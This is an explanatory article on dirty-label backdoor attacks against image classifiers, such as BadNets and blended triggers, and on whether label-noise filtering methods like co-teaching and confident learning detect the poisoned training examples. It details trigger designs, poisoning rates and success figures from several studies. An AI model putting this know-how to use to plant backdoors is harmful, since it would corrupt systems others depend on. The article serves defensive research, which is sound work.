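# Label-noise cleaning and loss-based filtering as defenses against dirty-label backdoors

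## What is a dirty-label backdoor, and why might label-noise methods catch it?

A dirty-label backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning classifier by tampering with its training data. The attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples and gives those examples a wrong label. The trained classifier behaves normally on ordinary inputs but assigns inputs with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. Wrong labels are an old problem in machine learning, mostly because human annotators make mistakes, and researchers have built many methods for training despite them. Because the attack depends on wrong labels, these methods might also defend against it.

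A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters on a dataset of labelled inputs to lower the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the labelled class a low probability. The algorithm doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If enough pictures of road signs with a yellow sticker are labelled "speed limit", training pushes the classifier to predict "speed limit" for signs with that sticker, because doing so lowers the loss.

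The target class is the class that the attacker wants the classifier to assign to inputs containing the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formulas for three numbers that describe an attack's results. In these formulas, f is the trained classifier, T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, and t is the target class.

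- The poisoning rate is the number of training examples that the attacker has altered, divided by the number of all training examples.
- Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) equals the true class, for ordinary test inputs without the trigger.
- The attack success rate is the probability that f(T(x)) = t. It makes sense to count only test inputs from other classes, because an input that already belongs to the target class would count as a success with or without a backdoor.

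An attacker wants a high attack success rate without lowering clean accuracy, since the model's owner will probably test it on ordinary data before using it. A success rate slightly above zero is weak evidence of a backdoor. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) trained a classifier on only correct labels and found that it classified 6.1% of triggered dog pictures as cats, because it confuses dogs with cats. The figure for trucks and deer was 0.1%.

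These attacks are called "dirty-label" because the altered examples have labels that do not fit them. In a clean-label backdoor, the triggered examples keep their correct labels, which makes the attack harder to mount but removes the mismatch that a label check is designed to detect.

### Two standard attacks

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested simple triggers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They lit up either a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of the image, which is always dark in the originals. They added triggered copies of randomly chosen training images to the dataset, with the label changed from one digit to another, and retrained the network. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in every case the network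 classified at least 99.9% of triggered images as the attacker's digit.

A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, an image of a bomb or an image of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the backdoored network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for those with one. Gu and his co-authors then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

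The blended attack spreads the trigger over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a fixed picture k into each image x by the formula

α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the picture shows. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise. A small α in the training images makes the trigger hard for a person to notice, and the attacker can use a larger α later, when presenting a triggered image to the finished system. Their victim was a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With the noise pattern at α = 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use, 115 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of 97.43%. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, against 97.83% for a network trained without poisons. Strength matters, though: the same network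 fell for the pattern only 1.83% of the time when the attacker blended it in at 0.1.

Those 115 images are about 0.02% of the dataset. Low poisoning rates also suffice on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes used in much of this research. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found that four of the six attacks they ran on CIFAR-10 came close to a 100% success rate with only 0.5% of the training images poisoned.

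### What the attacker and the defender can do

In the original BadNets scenario, a customer sends data to a company, which trains a network and returns it with a backdoor. Label-noise methods are useless there because the victim takes no part in the training. They become relevant in the setting that Chen and colleagues studied, where the attacker only contributes labelled examples to a dataset and someone else trains on it. This attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training data, and could be a single dishonest member of a data-collection team. Dey and Islam add that bad labels could also come from crowd workers or a shared "teacher" model, which often supply the labels and are outside the control of the final model's owner.

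The defender runs the training and can change any part of it, including by dropping, reweighting or relabeling examples. Li and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know what proportion of the examples are poisoned or how they are distributed. In Dey and Islam's stricter setting, the defender has no verified clean subset or trusted test data, doesn't know which classes are involved or what the trigger looks like, and has no sign that anyone attacked the dataset.

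Many filters require the defender to choose in advance how much data to remove, which is hard without knowing the number of poisons. If the defender removes too little, poisons stay in the training set, and even a few dozen may be enough to implant the backdoor. Removing too much discards good data, and as Li and colleagues observe, the dataset may have been completely clean.

Simple inspection can miss poisoned images. Chen and colleagues considered counting the examples under each label, since poisoning should make the target class unusually large, but their face dataset was so uneven before any poisoning that a large class was not evidence of an attack. They also tested outlier removal against two of their attacks, one of which blends a faint pair of glasses onto faces. Discarding the 5% of training images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned images.

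### The case for treating poisons as label noise

The outlier test fails, which is a good reason to examine the labels. If the poisoned images look like ordinary images, the label is the most visibly wrong part of the example.

"Label noise" is the general term for wrong labels in a training set. Researchers usually simulate it in one of two ways. In symmetric noise, each label has a fixed chance of being swapped for that of a random other class. In pair noise, all the mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label, as if an annotator kept mistaking cats for dogs. *Co-teaching* (2018) introduced a method where two networks pick low-loss training examples for each other, and tested it under severe noise, with symmetric noise at 20% and 50% and pair noise at 45%. In one set of tests with 45% pair noise, ordinary training reached 56.52% accuracy and co-teaching reached 87.63%.

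The standard small patch used to poison a CIFAR-10 image changes 9 of its 1,024 pixels, by Dey and Islam's count. Any annotator would still label a truck with nine altered pixels as a truck, so if its label is "deer", it is for nearly all purposes a mislabelled truck. The blended trigger changes every pixel, but so faintly that the same argument applies. The poisoned pair (T(x), t) is therefore close to (x, t), the original image with the wrong label, which is ordinary label noise. A method that can recognise label noise should have a fair chance of recognising the poisoned example too.

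Some backdoor defenses already use label-noise methods. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023), which aims to protect text classifiers, observes that an attacker who inserts triggers and changes labels creates "the problem of noisy labels", and adds a denoising step to its defense for that reason. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) uses a loss function from the label-noise literature in one of its stages, and reports that other label-noise methods work there too. Both defenses combine the noise method with other components, so neither result shows that it would stop a backdoor on its own.

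Dey and Islam study FLIP, an attack that changes only labels and leaves every image untouched, so its poison is literally label noise. With 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, the model classified 99.7% of triggered images from the source class as the target class. FLIP is a borderline case here because no training image carries the trigger, and because the attacker selects the label changes through a long optimisation, so they are far from random. But it shows that wrong labels alone can implant a backdoor.

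At first sight, a dirty-label backdoor also looks like a mild case of label noise, which favours the defender. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of its ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 500 images, 1% of the training set, from the nine non-target classes, adds the trigger to each and changes its label to the target class. The target class now has 5,500 images, of which 500, or 9.1%, are mislabelled. The labels in the other nine classes are all still correct. In the co-teaching experiments, by comparison, between 20% and 50% of all labels were wrong.

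Label noise can become severe in the target class. With K classes of equal size and a poisoning rate of ρ, the share of wrong labels in that class is ρK / (1 + ρK). For CIFAR-10, this gives the following values:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Images labelled as the target class | Share of those that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 250 | 5,250 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% |
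| 5% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 33.3% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50.0% |

The last row is plausible, since Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 in some of their experiments. The number of classes matters as much as the poisoning rate. With a hundred equal classes instead of ten, a poisoning rate of 1% makes half of the labels in the target class wrong. The face recognition attack used a dataset with about 470 images per person on average, so 115 poisons would make up about a fifth of the images under the target's name, but only a tiny fraction of the whole dataset. The overall poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to what a method that examines labels class by class would encounter in the target class.

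### What the analogy leaves out

The argument from closeness works only if small changes to an input cause only small changes in the classifier's output. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, and a successful backdoor is a counterexample, because adding a nine-pixel patch that may seem insignificant to a person changes the network's answer for the same truck.

The trigger can be decisive because every poisoned example contains it. Li and colleagues describe a backdoor attack as adding an explicit correlation between the trigger and the target class, and there is direct evidence that networks learn the trigger as a separate feature. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit network that appeared to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign network, but three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was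 present. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* reports that, across several attacks, poisoned examples cluster together in the internal representation a network learns from poisoned data, regardless of what they originally depicted.

Unlike the poisoned images, a frog, a ship and a horse labelled "cat" by random error share no visible property that a network could use to predict that label. Pair noise is a closer match, because the mislabelled examples share a true class. Yet at 45% pair noise, 55% of the dogs are still labelled "dog", so a dog's features still predict the right label better than the wrong one. In the CIFAR-10 example, all 500 images with the trigger carry the target label, so a network can fit them with a single rule about the trigger, whereas it can fit 500 random errors only by memorising them more or less one at a time.

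## How do label-noise methods decide which labels are wrong?

A network takes longer to memorise random label errors than to learn patterns that many examples share. Most label-noise methods rely on this delay, because a mislabelled example tends to have a high loss until the network has memorised its label.

### Patterns first, errors later

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. Suppose symmetric noise makes 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Then 60% of the trucks are still labelled "truck", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 4.4%. A network that had learned only to recognise trucks would minimise its average loss by outputting these probabilities for every truck. Its loss would be −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 on a correctly labelled truck and −ln 0.044 ≈ 3.11 on a mislabelled one. It can lower the loss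 on a mislabelled truck only by using details that distinguish that picture from other trucks. A large network eventually does this, and both losses fall towards zero.

The gradient gives an informal explanation for why the model learns the general pattern first. Each training step uses it to change the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Correctly labelled trucks contribute similar changes, which add up, while random errors contribute conflicting changes, which partly cancel out.

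In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors and again with 40% systematic ones. In both cases, the network was more accurate early in training on the correctly labelled examples than on the mislabelled ones. They report the same gap for one backdoor attack with 250 poisoned images.

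The gap in loss between wrong and right labels shrinks as training continues. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked it in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using the noisiest set of labels in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators. In that set, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.980 after two epochs (passes through the training data). After 40 epochs, the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels and the AUC had fallen to 0.757. Over the same period, the share of examples where the network's prediction disagreed with the given label fell from 39.5%, close to the true share of wrong labels, to 0.6%.

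A defender who uses the loss therefore has to measure it early in training or stop the network from training on the suspicious examples. Two epochs may be unusually early, since these networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

### Keeping the examples with the lowest loss

Self-paced learning trains on examples whose loss is below a threshold and gradually raises the threshold to add harder examples. If the threshold keeps rising, it adds the mislabeled examples too.

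Iterative trimmed loss minimisation, Shen and Sanghavi's method, keeps a fixed share of the data instead. With n training examples, the goal is to find the parameters θ and the subset S that minimise

Σ f_θ(s_i), summed over the examples i in S, where S contains αn examples.

Here f_θ(s_i) is the loss on example i and α is the share to keep. Solving for both at once is intractable in general, because the best subset depends on the parameters and the parameters depend on the subset. The algorithm alternates between them:

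1. Train a network on all the data.
2. Compute the loss of every example and select the αn examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the selected examples only, either from scratch or from the current parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 2 ranks the whole dataset each time, so an example that the algorithm dropped in one round can return in the next.

The defender has to choose α, which also sets the forget rate, 1 − α. Suppose 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels are wrong. With α = 0.85, the algorithm drops 7,500 examples, so at least 2,500 wrong labels stay in even if the ranking is perfect. With α = 0.75, it drops 12,500 examples, at least 2,500 of which have correct labels. Shen and Sanghavi's theory requires the cautious choice, with α below the true share of correct examples. They prove for linear regression that, if this condition holds and enough of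 the data is correct, each round at least halves the distance between the learned parameters and the true ones, apart from a term for ordinary measurement noise. This result holds even when the wrong outputs are arbitrary.

That proof covers data with wrong outputs and unaltered inputs, whereas a backdoor attacker also alters the inputs. A second theorem is closer to the backdoor case because it lets the bad examples follow a consistent rule of their own. The algorithm then approaches whichever rule its current parameters are closer to, provided α is smaller than the share of examples that follow that rule. The correct rule has an advantage only because most of the data follows it and the starting point is suitable.

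### Co-teaching: two networks exchange their selections

Co-teaching makes the selection inside each mini-batch, the small group of examples that a network processes before each update of its parameters. Two networks with different random starting parameters see the same mini-batch. Each one computes the loss of every example and selects the share R(T) with the lowest loss. The first network then updates its parameters on the second network's selection, and the second on the first's. The share they keep is

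R(T) = 1 − min(τ, τT/T_k),

where T is the current epoch, τ is the forget rate and T_k is the number of epochs over which the discarded share rises from zero to τ. With τ = 0.2, T_k = 10 and mini-batches of 128, each network selects about 125 examples in epoch 1, 115 in epoch 5 and 102 from epoch 10 onwards. At the start, the losses say little about the labels and the networks have memorised almost nothing, so there is little reason to discard much. The discarded share grows as memorisation becomes a danger.

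The method uses two networks because a single network would reinforce its own mistakes. If a wrong label enters its selection, the update lowers the loss on that example, which makes the network more likely to select it again. Two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes, so an example that one has wrongly accepted may still have a high loss in the other. Exchanging selections can't correct a mistake that both networks make. *Co-teaching* supports the method with experiments and leaves the theoretical analysis to future work.

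Co-teaching ranks all the examples in a mini-batch together, whatever their labels, which is a drawback when the errors are concentrated in one class. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained networks to separate real events in telescope images, such as supernovae, from false detections, called "bogus". They moved simulated events into the bogus class until 15%, 25% or 35% of its labels were wrong, while the other class's labels stayed correct. A dirty-label backdoor also concentrates its errors in one class, the target class.

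With 35% of the "bogus" labels wrong, ordinary training reached 81.2% accuracy and co-teaching reached 83.1%. A variant of co-teaching with a separate forget rate for each class reached 87.1%, although it did no better than the standard version when 25% were wrong (89.1% against 89.4%). Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set the forget rates based on how many errors they had added and to which class, which someone defending against a backdoor usually doesn't know.

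### Ranking by gradient instead of loss

*Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (2021) proposes a filter called PRL(L), short for "provable robust learning", that ranks examples by the size of their loss-layer gradient, which describes how the loss changes with the network's outputs. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the product of this factor and a second one, which describes how the outputs change with the parameters. A wrong label affects only the first factor. In each mini-batch, PRL(L) removes the share ε of examples with the largest loss-layer gradients and averages the gradients of the rest.

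The aim is to keep this average close to what clean data would have given. The first factor has one entry per network output, ten for CIFAR-10, while the full gradient has one entry per parameter, often millions. The theoretical error bound therefore depends on the number of outputs, not the number of parameters. It holds for any wrong labels, including ones an attacker chose, as long as their share is at most ε and the inputs are intact. The defender has to supply ε, which plays the same role as a forget rate.

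For cross-entropy, the loss-layer gradient is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the given label. Its length depends on all the probabilities, whereas the loss depends only on the one for the given label. This can reverse the order of two examples in a ten-class problem:

| Probability of the given label | Remaining probability | Loss | Length of loss-layer gradient |
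| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | spread evenly over the nine other classes | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | all on one other class | 1.61 | 1.13 |

A loss filter would remove the first example before the second, and PRL(L) would do the opposite. The first could be an unusual but correctly labelled picture that the network can't classify. In the second, the network strongly favours one other class, as you would expect for a mislabelled truck. With only two classes, both methods rank examples identically, because the probability of the given label determines the probability of the other.

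Ranking by gradient size doesn't solve the problem of memorisation. Once the network gives the wrong label a probability near 1, both the loss and the loss-layer gradient are close to zero. Li, Fan and colleagues tested a related score, the size of the gradient over weights in the network's last four blocks. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, this score had an AUC of 0.748 after 40 epochs, about the same as the loss.

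### Confident learning

Confident learning avoids one form of memorisation by judging each label with a network that never trained on it. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) split the training set into four parts and trained four networks, each on three of the parts. Each network then predicted class probabilities for the part it had not seen, so every example received a held-out prediction.

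The next step is to set a threshold for each class. For class j it is the mean held-out probability of j among the examples labelled j:

t_j = (1/|X_j|) · Σ p_j(x), summed over the examples x in X_j,

where X_j is the set of examples labelled j and p_j(x) is the held-out probability that x belongs to j. A class that the network tends to predict with high confidence thus gets a high threshold, and a difficult class gets a lower one.

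Suppose an annotator labels a trigger-free picture of a truck as "deer". Of the images labelled "deer", 90% really are deer, with a mean held-out deer probability of 0.80, and the other 10% are errors with a mean of 0.05. The deer threshold is the average over both groups, 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. Suppose the truck threshold is 0.82. For this picture, the network predicts truck with probability 0.88, automobile with 0.07 and deer with 0.03. The truck probability passes its threshold and the deer probability doesn't, so if the automobile probability is also below its threshold, the method counts the picture as "labelled deer, probably truck". When an example passes several thresholds, the method chooses the class with the highest probability.

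These counts form a table called the confident joint, with a row for each given label and a column for each probable true class. Counts off the diagonal are suspected label errors. If the truck probability had been 0.75, the network would still have predicted truck, but the probability would have fallen below the threshold and the method would not have counted the picture. A simpler method that flags every disagreement between prediction and label would have caught it.

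The default rule in the paper removes the examples counted off the diagonal. Other rules first scale up the counts to allow for the examples that passed no threshold. Suppose 5,000 images have the label "deer", and the method counts 3,000 as deer, 150 as trucks and 50 as other classes. It counted 3,200 in all, so it estimates that 150/3,200 × 5,000 ≈ 234 of the images are trucks. One rule removes the 234 images with the largest difference between truck and deer probability. Our picture has a difference of 0.85, so it would probably be among them. Another rule estimates the total number of errors in the class, here about 313, and removes the 313 images with the lowest deer probability. The strictest rule removes an image only if both rules select it.

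The defender doesn't have to set a forget rate, because the method estimates the number of errors itself. It needs several extra training runs and labels good enough to produce informative predictions. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error exactly, even with imperfect probabilities, as long as the inaccuracies don't push those probabilities across the thresholds. They also assume that the chance of a particular wrong label depends only on the true class, so every truck is equally likely to be mislabeled "deer". A backdoored dataset violates this assumption because the chance also depends on whether the truck carries the trigger.

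### Changing the label instead of removing the example

Removing an example also discards a picture that could still be useful. Relabelling keeps the picture and replaces all or part of its label with a prediction. Bootstrapping does this gradually by training on a mixture of the given label and the network's current prediction, β · (given label) + (1 − β) · (prediction). If β = 0.8 and the prediction for the truck above is unchanged, the training target becomes about 0.81 deer and 0.18 truck. The defender decides how far to trust the given labels by choosing β.

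A pseudo-label replaces the given label completely, usually with the network's most probable class and often only if that class's probability exceeds a set threshold. If the prediction is wrong, training on it makes the network more confident in the mistake. Northcutt and colleagues prefer removing suspect examples to relabelling them, partly because repeated relabelling can fail to converge properly.

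DivideMix combines relabelling with co-teaching's two networks. After a short warm-up on all the data, it fits two bell curves to the distribution of losses and uses them to calculate the probability that each example belongs to the low-loss group. Examples with a high probability stay in the labelled set, where the method mixes their given labels with the network's predictions. It replaces the labels of the other examples with the average of both networks' predictions. Each network trains on the other's division of the data. Because the bell curves determine how many examples fall into each group, DivideMix doesn't need a forget rate. But it still depends on wrong labels having the higher loss, and the defender must end the warm-up before the networks memorise those labels.

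Li, Fan and colleagues tested their own relabelling rule in 19 noisy settings, using networks that had already fitted the wrong labels. When a label was wrong, the rule proposed the true class in 39% to 93% of cases, with a median of 73%. A defender who accepted every proposal would often replace one wrong label with another.

### Results on natural label errors

The same study compared two ways of finding wrong labels, confident learning and the loss, on both human and artificial label errors. Higher values in the table mean that the method separates wrong labels from right ones better. CIFAR-100N has human labels for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

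| Labels | Share wrong in the audited sample | AUC of loss, epoch 2 | AUC of loss, epoch 40 | AUC of confident learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10N, mildest set | 8.3% | 0.990 | 0.880 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest set | 39.4% | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 58.4% | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 0.932 | 0.799 | 0.925 |

On these labels, the early loss of a single network ranks examples as well as confident learning does, and confident learning needs four more training runs. However, confident learning also sets the cutoff for flagging a label as wrong. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N set, it flagged 34.3% of the examples, and 92.7% of those flags were correct. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which the study treats as correct, it still flagged 4.6% of the examples.

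Li, Fan and colleagues propose an alternative for networks that have already memorised the wrong labels. It compares how an example's gradient is distributed over the weights with the typical distribution for each class, ignoring the gradient's size. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N set, its AUC was still 0.965 after 40 epochs. These results come from the method's inventors, in a preliminary version of their paper.

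Confident learning did much worse when the errors followed a pattern. When 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class were moved to one fixed, similar class, its AUC fell to 0.691, and only 56% of the labels it flagged were wrong. CIFAR-100N has about the same share of wrong labels, so the amount of noise can't explain the difference.

The errors in RVL-CDIP also follow a pattern. This standard benchmark for document classification contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven volunteers inspect every page over about two years, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. They then ran cleanlab, the standard software for confident learning, at its default settings on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models trained on the training set. In the test set, 11.8%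 of the labels were wrong, counting those the reviewers couldn't settle. Depending on the model, confident learning estimated that only 2.0% to 6.0% were wrong. It found 10.5% to 22.8% of the errors, and 39.7% to 57.1% of its flags were correct. Flagging every label that differed from the model's prediction found more of the errors, 23.5% to 38.4%, with a similar share of correct flags.

Confident learning found errors at about the same rate whether or not a correct category existed, so the low detection rate isn't explained by the many mislabelled pages that fit none of the 16 categories. Larson and Leach attribute the failure to errors that repeat in the same direction. Of the pages labelled "letter" that they could assign to another category, 83.9% were memos. A model trained on many memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels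 even on pages it has never seen. The most accurate of the eleven models found the smallest share of the errors, which fits this explanation, since its accuracy partly reflects how well it had learned the mistaken labels. Held-out predictions prevent a network from memorising the label it is judging, but not from learning the same mistake from the rest of the data.

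## Do poisoned examples have a high loss or a low one?

Poisoned examples can have a high or a low loss, depending on how quickly the network learns the trigger. Shen and Sanghavi saw a network learn its poisoned examples later than its clean ones, whereas Li and colleagues saw networks learn the poisoned examples first. Discarding high-loss examples would remove the poisoned ones in the first case, but in the second it would keep them and increase their share of the remaining data.

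### Two experiments that disagree

Shen and Sanghavi took 250 images from one CIFAR-10 class, marked them with a small X or L, and relabelled them as another class, where they made up 5% of the images. The network fit these poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones but still learned the backdoor. In four attacks of this type, ordinary training produced networks that assigned between 96.3% and 98.1% of triggered test images to the target class. Shen and Sanghavi left open why neural networks fit clean images first, and when they would not.

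Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, with each of nine attacks and plotted the average training loss on clean and poisoned examples. In all nine cases, the loss fell faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. The network took longer to fit the poisons from SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on the image, and from FC and LBA, which target the network's internal features. Li and colleagues conclude that the loss falls faster on poisons from attacks with higher success rates. The relationship is loose, though, because the loss fell more slowly for SIG and LBA even though both had success rates above 99%.

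Li and colleagues cite Shen and Sanghavi's paper and remark that its backdoor attacks were "only limited to simple BadNets attacks". That can't fully explain the different results, because BadNets is also one of their own nine attacks, and the network learned it faster than the clean data. A more obvious difference is that Li and colleagues used twenty times as many poisoned examples.

Later measurements disagree about BadNets too. *DLP* (2024) used the same small network as Li and colleagues, WideResNet-16-1, and found that it was more accurate on BadNets poisons than on clean examples early in training. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, trained a different network on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the blended attack and SIG. In most cases the loss fell faster on the poisons than on clean examples, but with BadNets it fell more slowly. As in Shen and Sanghavi's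 experiment, the backdoor still reached a high success rate eventually.

### A toy model with two thresholds

A simple model can produce both results, though it is only an illustration with numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose there are two classes. An image's content adds a margin a in favour of its true class, and the trigger adds a margin b in favour of the target class. Margins are log-odds, so a class with margin m gets probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

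A clean example has a margin of a for its label, so its loss is ln(1 + e^(−a)). In a dirty-label poison, the content favours the true class but the label is the target class. The margin for the given label is therefore b − a, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(a−b)).

The attack works once b exceeds a, because the trigger then outweighs the content. The poison's loss falls below the clean loss only when b − a exceeds a, which means that b must exceed 2a. With a = 1, the clean loss is 0.31 and the model gives these values:

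| Trigger margin b | Poison loss | Prediction for a triggered image | Poison loss compared with clean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.31 | true class | higher |
| 1 | 0.69 | tie | higher |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | target class | higher |
| 2 | 0.31 | target class | equal |
| 4 | 0.05 | target class | lower |

At b = 0, the network does not respond to the trigger, so a poisoned example is just a mislabelled image, with the high loss that label-noise methods detect. Between b = 1 and b = 2, the backdoor already works, but poisoned examples still have a higher loss than clean ones. At b = 4, poisoned examples are easier to fit than clean ones.

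Both margins change during training. If the network learns the content first, a grows while b is still small, and the poisoned examples have a high loss for a while, which matches Shen and Sanghavi's result. If b quickly passes 2a, the loss curves look like those of Li and colleagues.

A linear classifier shows what determines the speed. Let s be the size of the change that the trigger makes to the input and w the weight that the classifier gives to that change, so that b = ws. One step of gradient descent on the average loss raises w in proportion to ρsq, where ρ is the poisoning rate and q is the probability that the classifier still gives to the poison's true class. The step therefore raises b in proportion to ρs²q. At first, twice as many poisons make b grow twice as fast, and a trigger twice as strong makes it grow four times as fast. A stronger trigger has this larger effect because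 it increases both the update to w and the change in b that results from a given update.

### The poisoning rate

Li and colleagues repeated the BadNets experiment with 1%, 5% and 10% of the images poisoned, and the loss on the poisoned images fell faster at each higher rate. *BackdoorBench* reports the same trend.

Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, provide evidence that changing only the poisoning rate can reverse whether poisoned or clean examples have the lower loss. They tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training, against a fixed pattern trigger. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it flagged 95% of the poisons and 1% of the clean examples. At 0.3%, it flagged 2% of the poisons and 5% of the clean examples, so poisons were less likely than clean examples to be in the low-loss group.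 The method alters training to widen the gap in loss, so these figures don't describe ordinary training exactly. They still suggest that the twentyfold difference in poisoning rate explains much of the disagreement between the two original experiments.

The gradients help to explain why the number of poisons matters. For the blended attack, *BackdoorBench* found that poisoned examples had larger gradients than clean ones, and that their gradients pointed in more similar directions, especially early in training. This held at every poisoning rate tested. Each poison therefore has an unusually strong influence, and the poisons reinforce one another as correctly labelled trucks do. But at a rate of 0.1%, there were too few poisons to dominate the updates.

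*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) supports the trend less directly. Its defense adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor, and the branch did so faster as the poisoning rate rose from 1% towards 50%.

### The strength of the trigger

*BackdoorBench* held the poisoning rate at 10% and found that the loss on blended-attack poisons fell faster as α, the trigger picture's share of the blended image, increased. The loss on SIG poisons also fell faster as the amplitude of SIG's wave pattern increased. The networks also forgot fewer poisons from one epoch to the next. When the poisoning rate and α were both high enough, they forgot poisons less often than clean examples.

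Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured speed differently. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a weight β and raised β from 0, where the poisons have no influence, to 1, where they count fully. A classifier that learns the backdoor at a lower β counts as "faster", regardless of how many epochs it takes. Doubling the side of the trigger patch, from 3 to 6 pixels on MNIST and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10, made the backdoor faster to learn, as did making a full-image trigger more visible. These experiments used simple two-class classifiers.

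Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive how the poisoning rate and trigger strength combine. They assume two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and relabels those examples as the other. For a linear classifier trained to its best fit, the trigger's contribution to the margin grows with πα² as long as it is small, which agrees with the calculation above. To approximate a network that learns its own features, they then add a unit that responds to the square of its input and align it with the trigger. The poisoned examples give this unit a weight proportional to πα², and its response to a triggered input grows with α², so its contribution to the margin grows with πα⁴.

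The exponent determines how much stronger the trigger must be when an attacker uses fewer poisons. With a hundredth as many poisons, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the feature-learning model needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. In a test based on MNIST images of 3s and 8s, with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the feature-learning model and 15% of the time on the linear model.

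The toy model's two thresholds also follow from these formulas. With few poisons and a strong trigger, the model fits the average poison as well as the average clean example when the attack success rate equals the clean accuracy. For classes that the model separates with 93% accuracy, raising the success rate from 50% to 93% takes 6.5 times as many poisons, or a trigger 1.6 times as strong in the feature-learning case. An attacker can therefore have a partly working backdoor whose poisons still look like label noise on average. The theory describes a fully trained model with a squared-error loss, so it doesn't predict the epoch at which the order reverses.

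### Training time and the choice of network

Cinà and colleagues also tested larger networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They started from pretrained networks and continued training for 10 or 50 epochs. Their attack used a perturbation spread over the image to move each class to the next one, instead of sending all classes to a single target. They report attack success rates of:

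| Network | Poisoning rate | After 10 epochs | After 50 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 41.6% | 52.6% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

Clean accuracy was at least 95.7% in every run. At the 5% rate, replacing ResNet18 with the larger ResNet50 helped the attack more than training five times as long. At 15%, the longer training made almost no difference because the networks had already learned most of the backdoor. These results measure attack success rather than loss, but in the toy model both depend on how far b has grown relative to a.

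Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, slowed backdoor learning in the simple classifiers. This may be because, in the linear formula b = ws, a small trigger needs a large weight w to make b large, and the penalty discourages large weights. Some regularisation settings gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate, but fewer did so when the trigger was larger or more visible.

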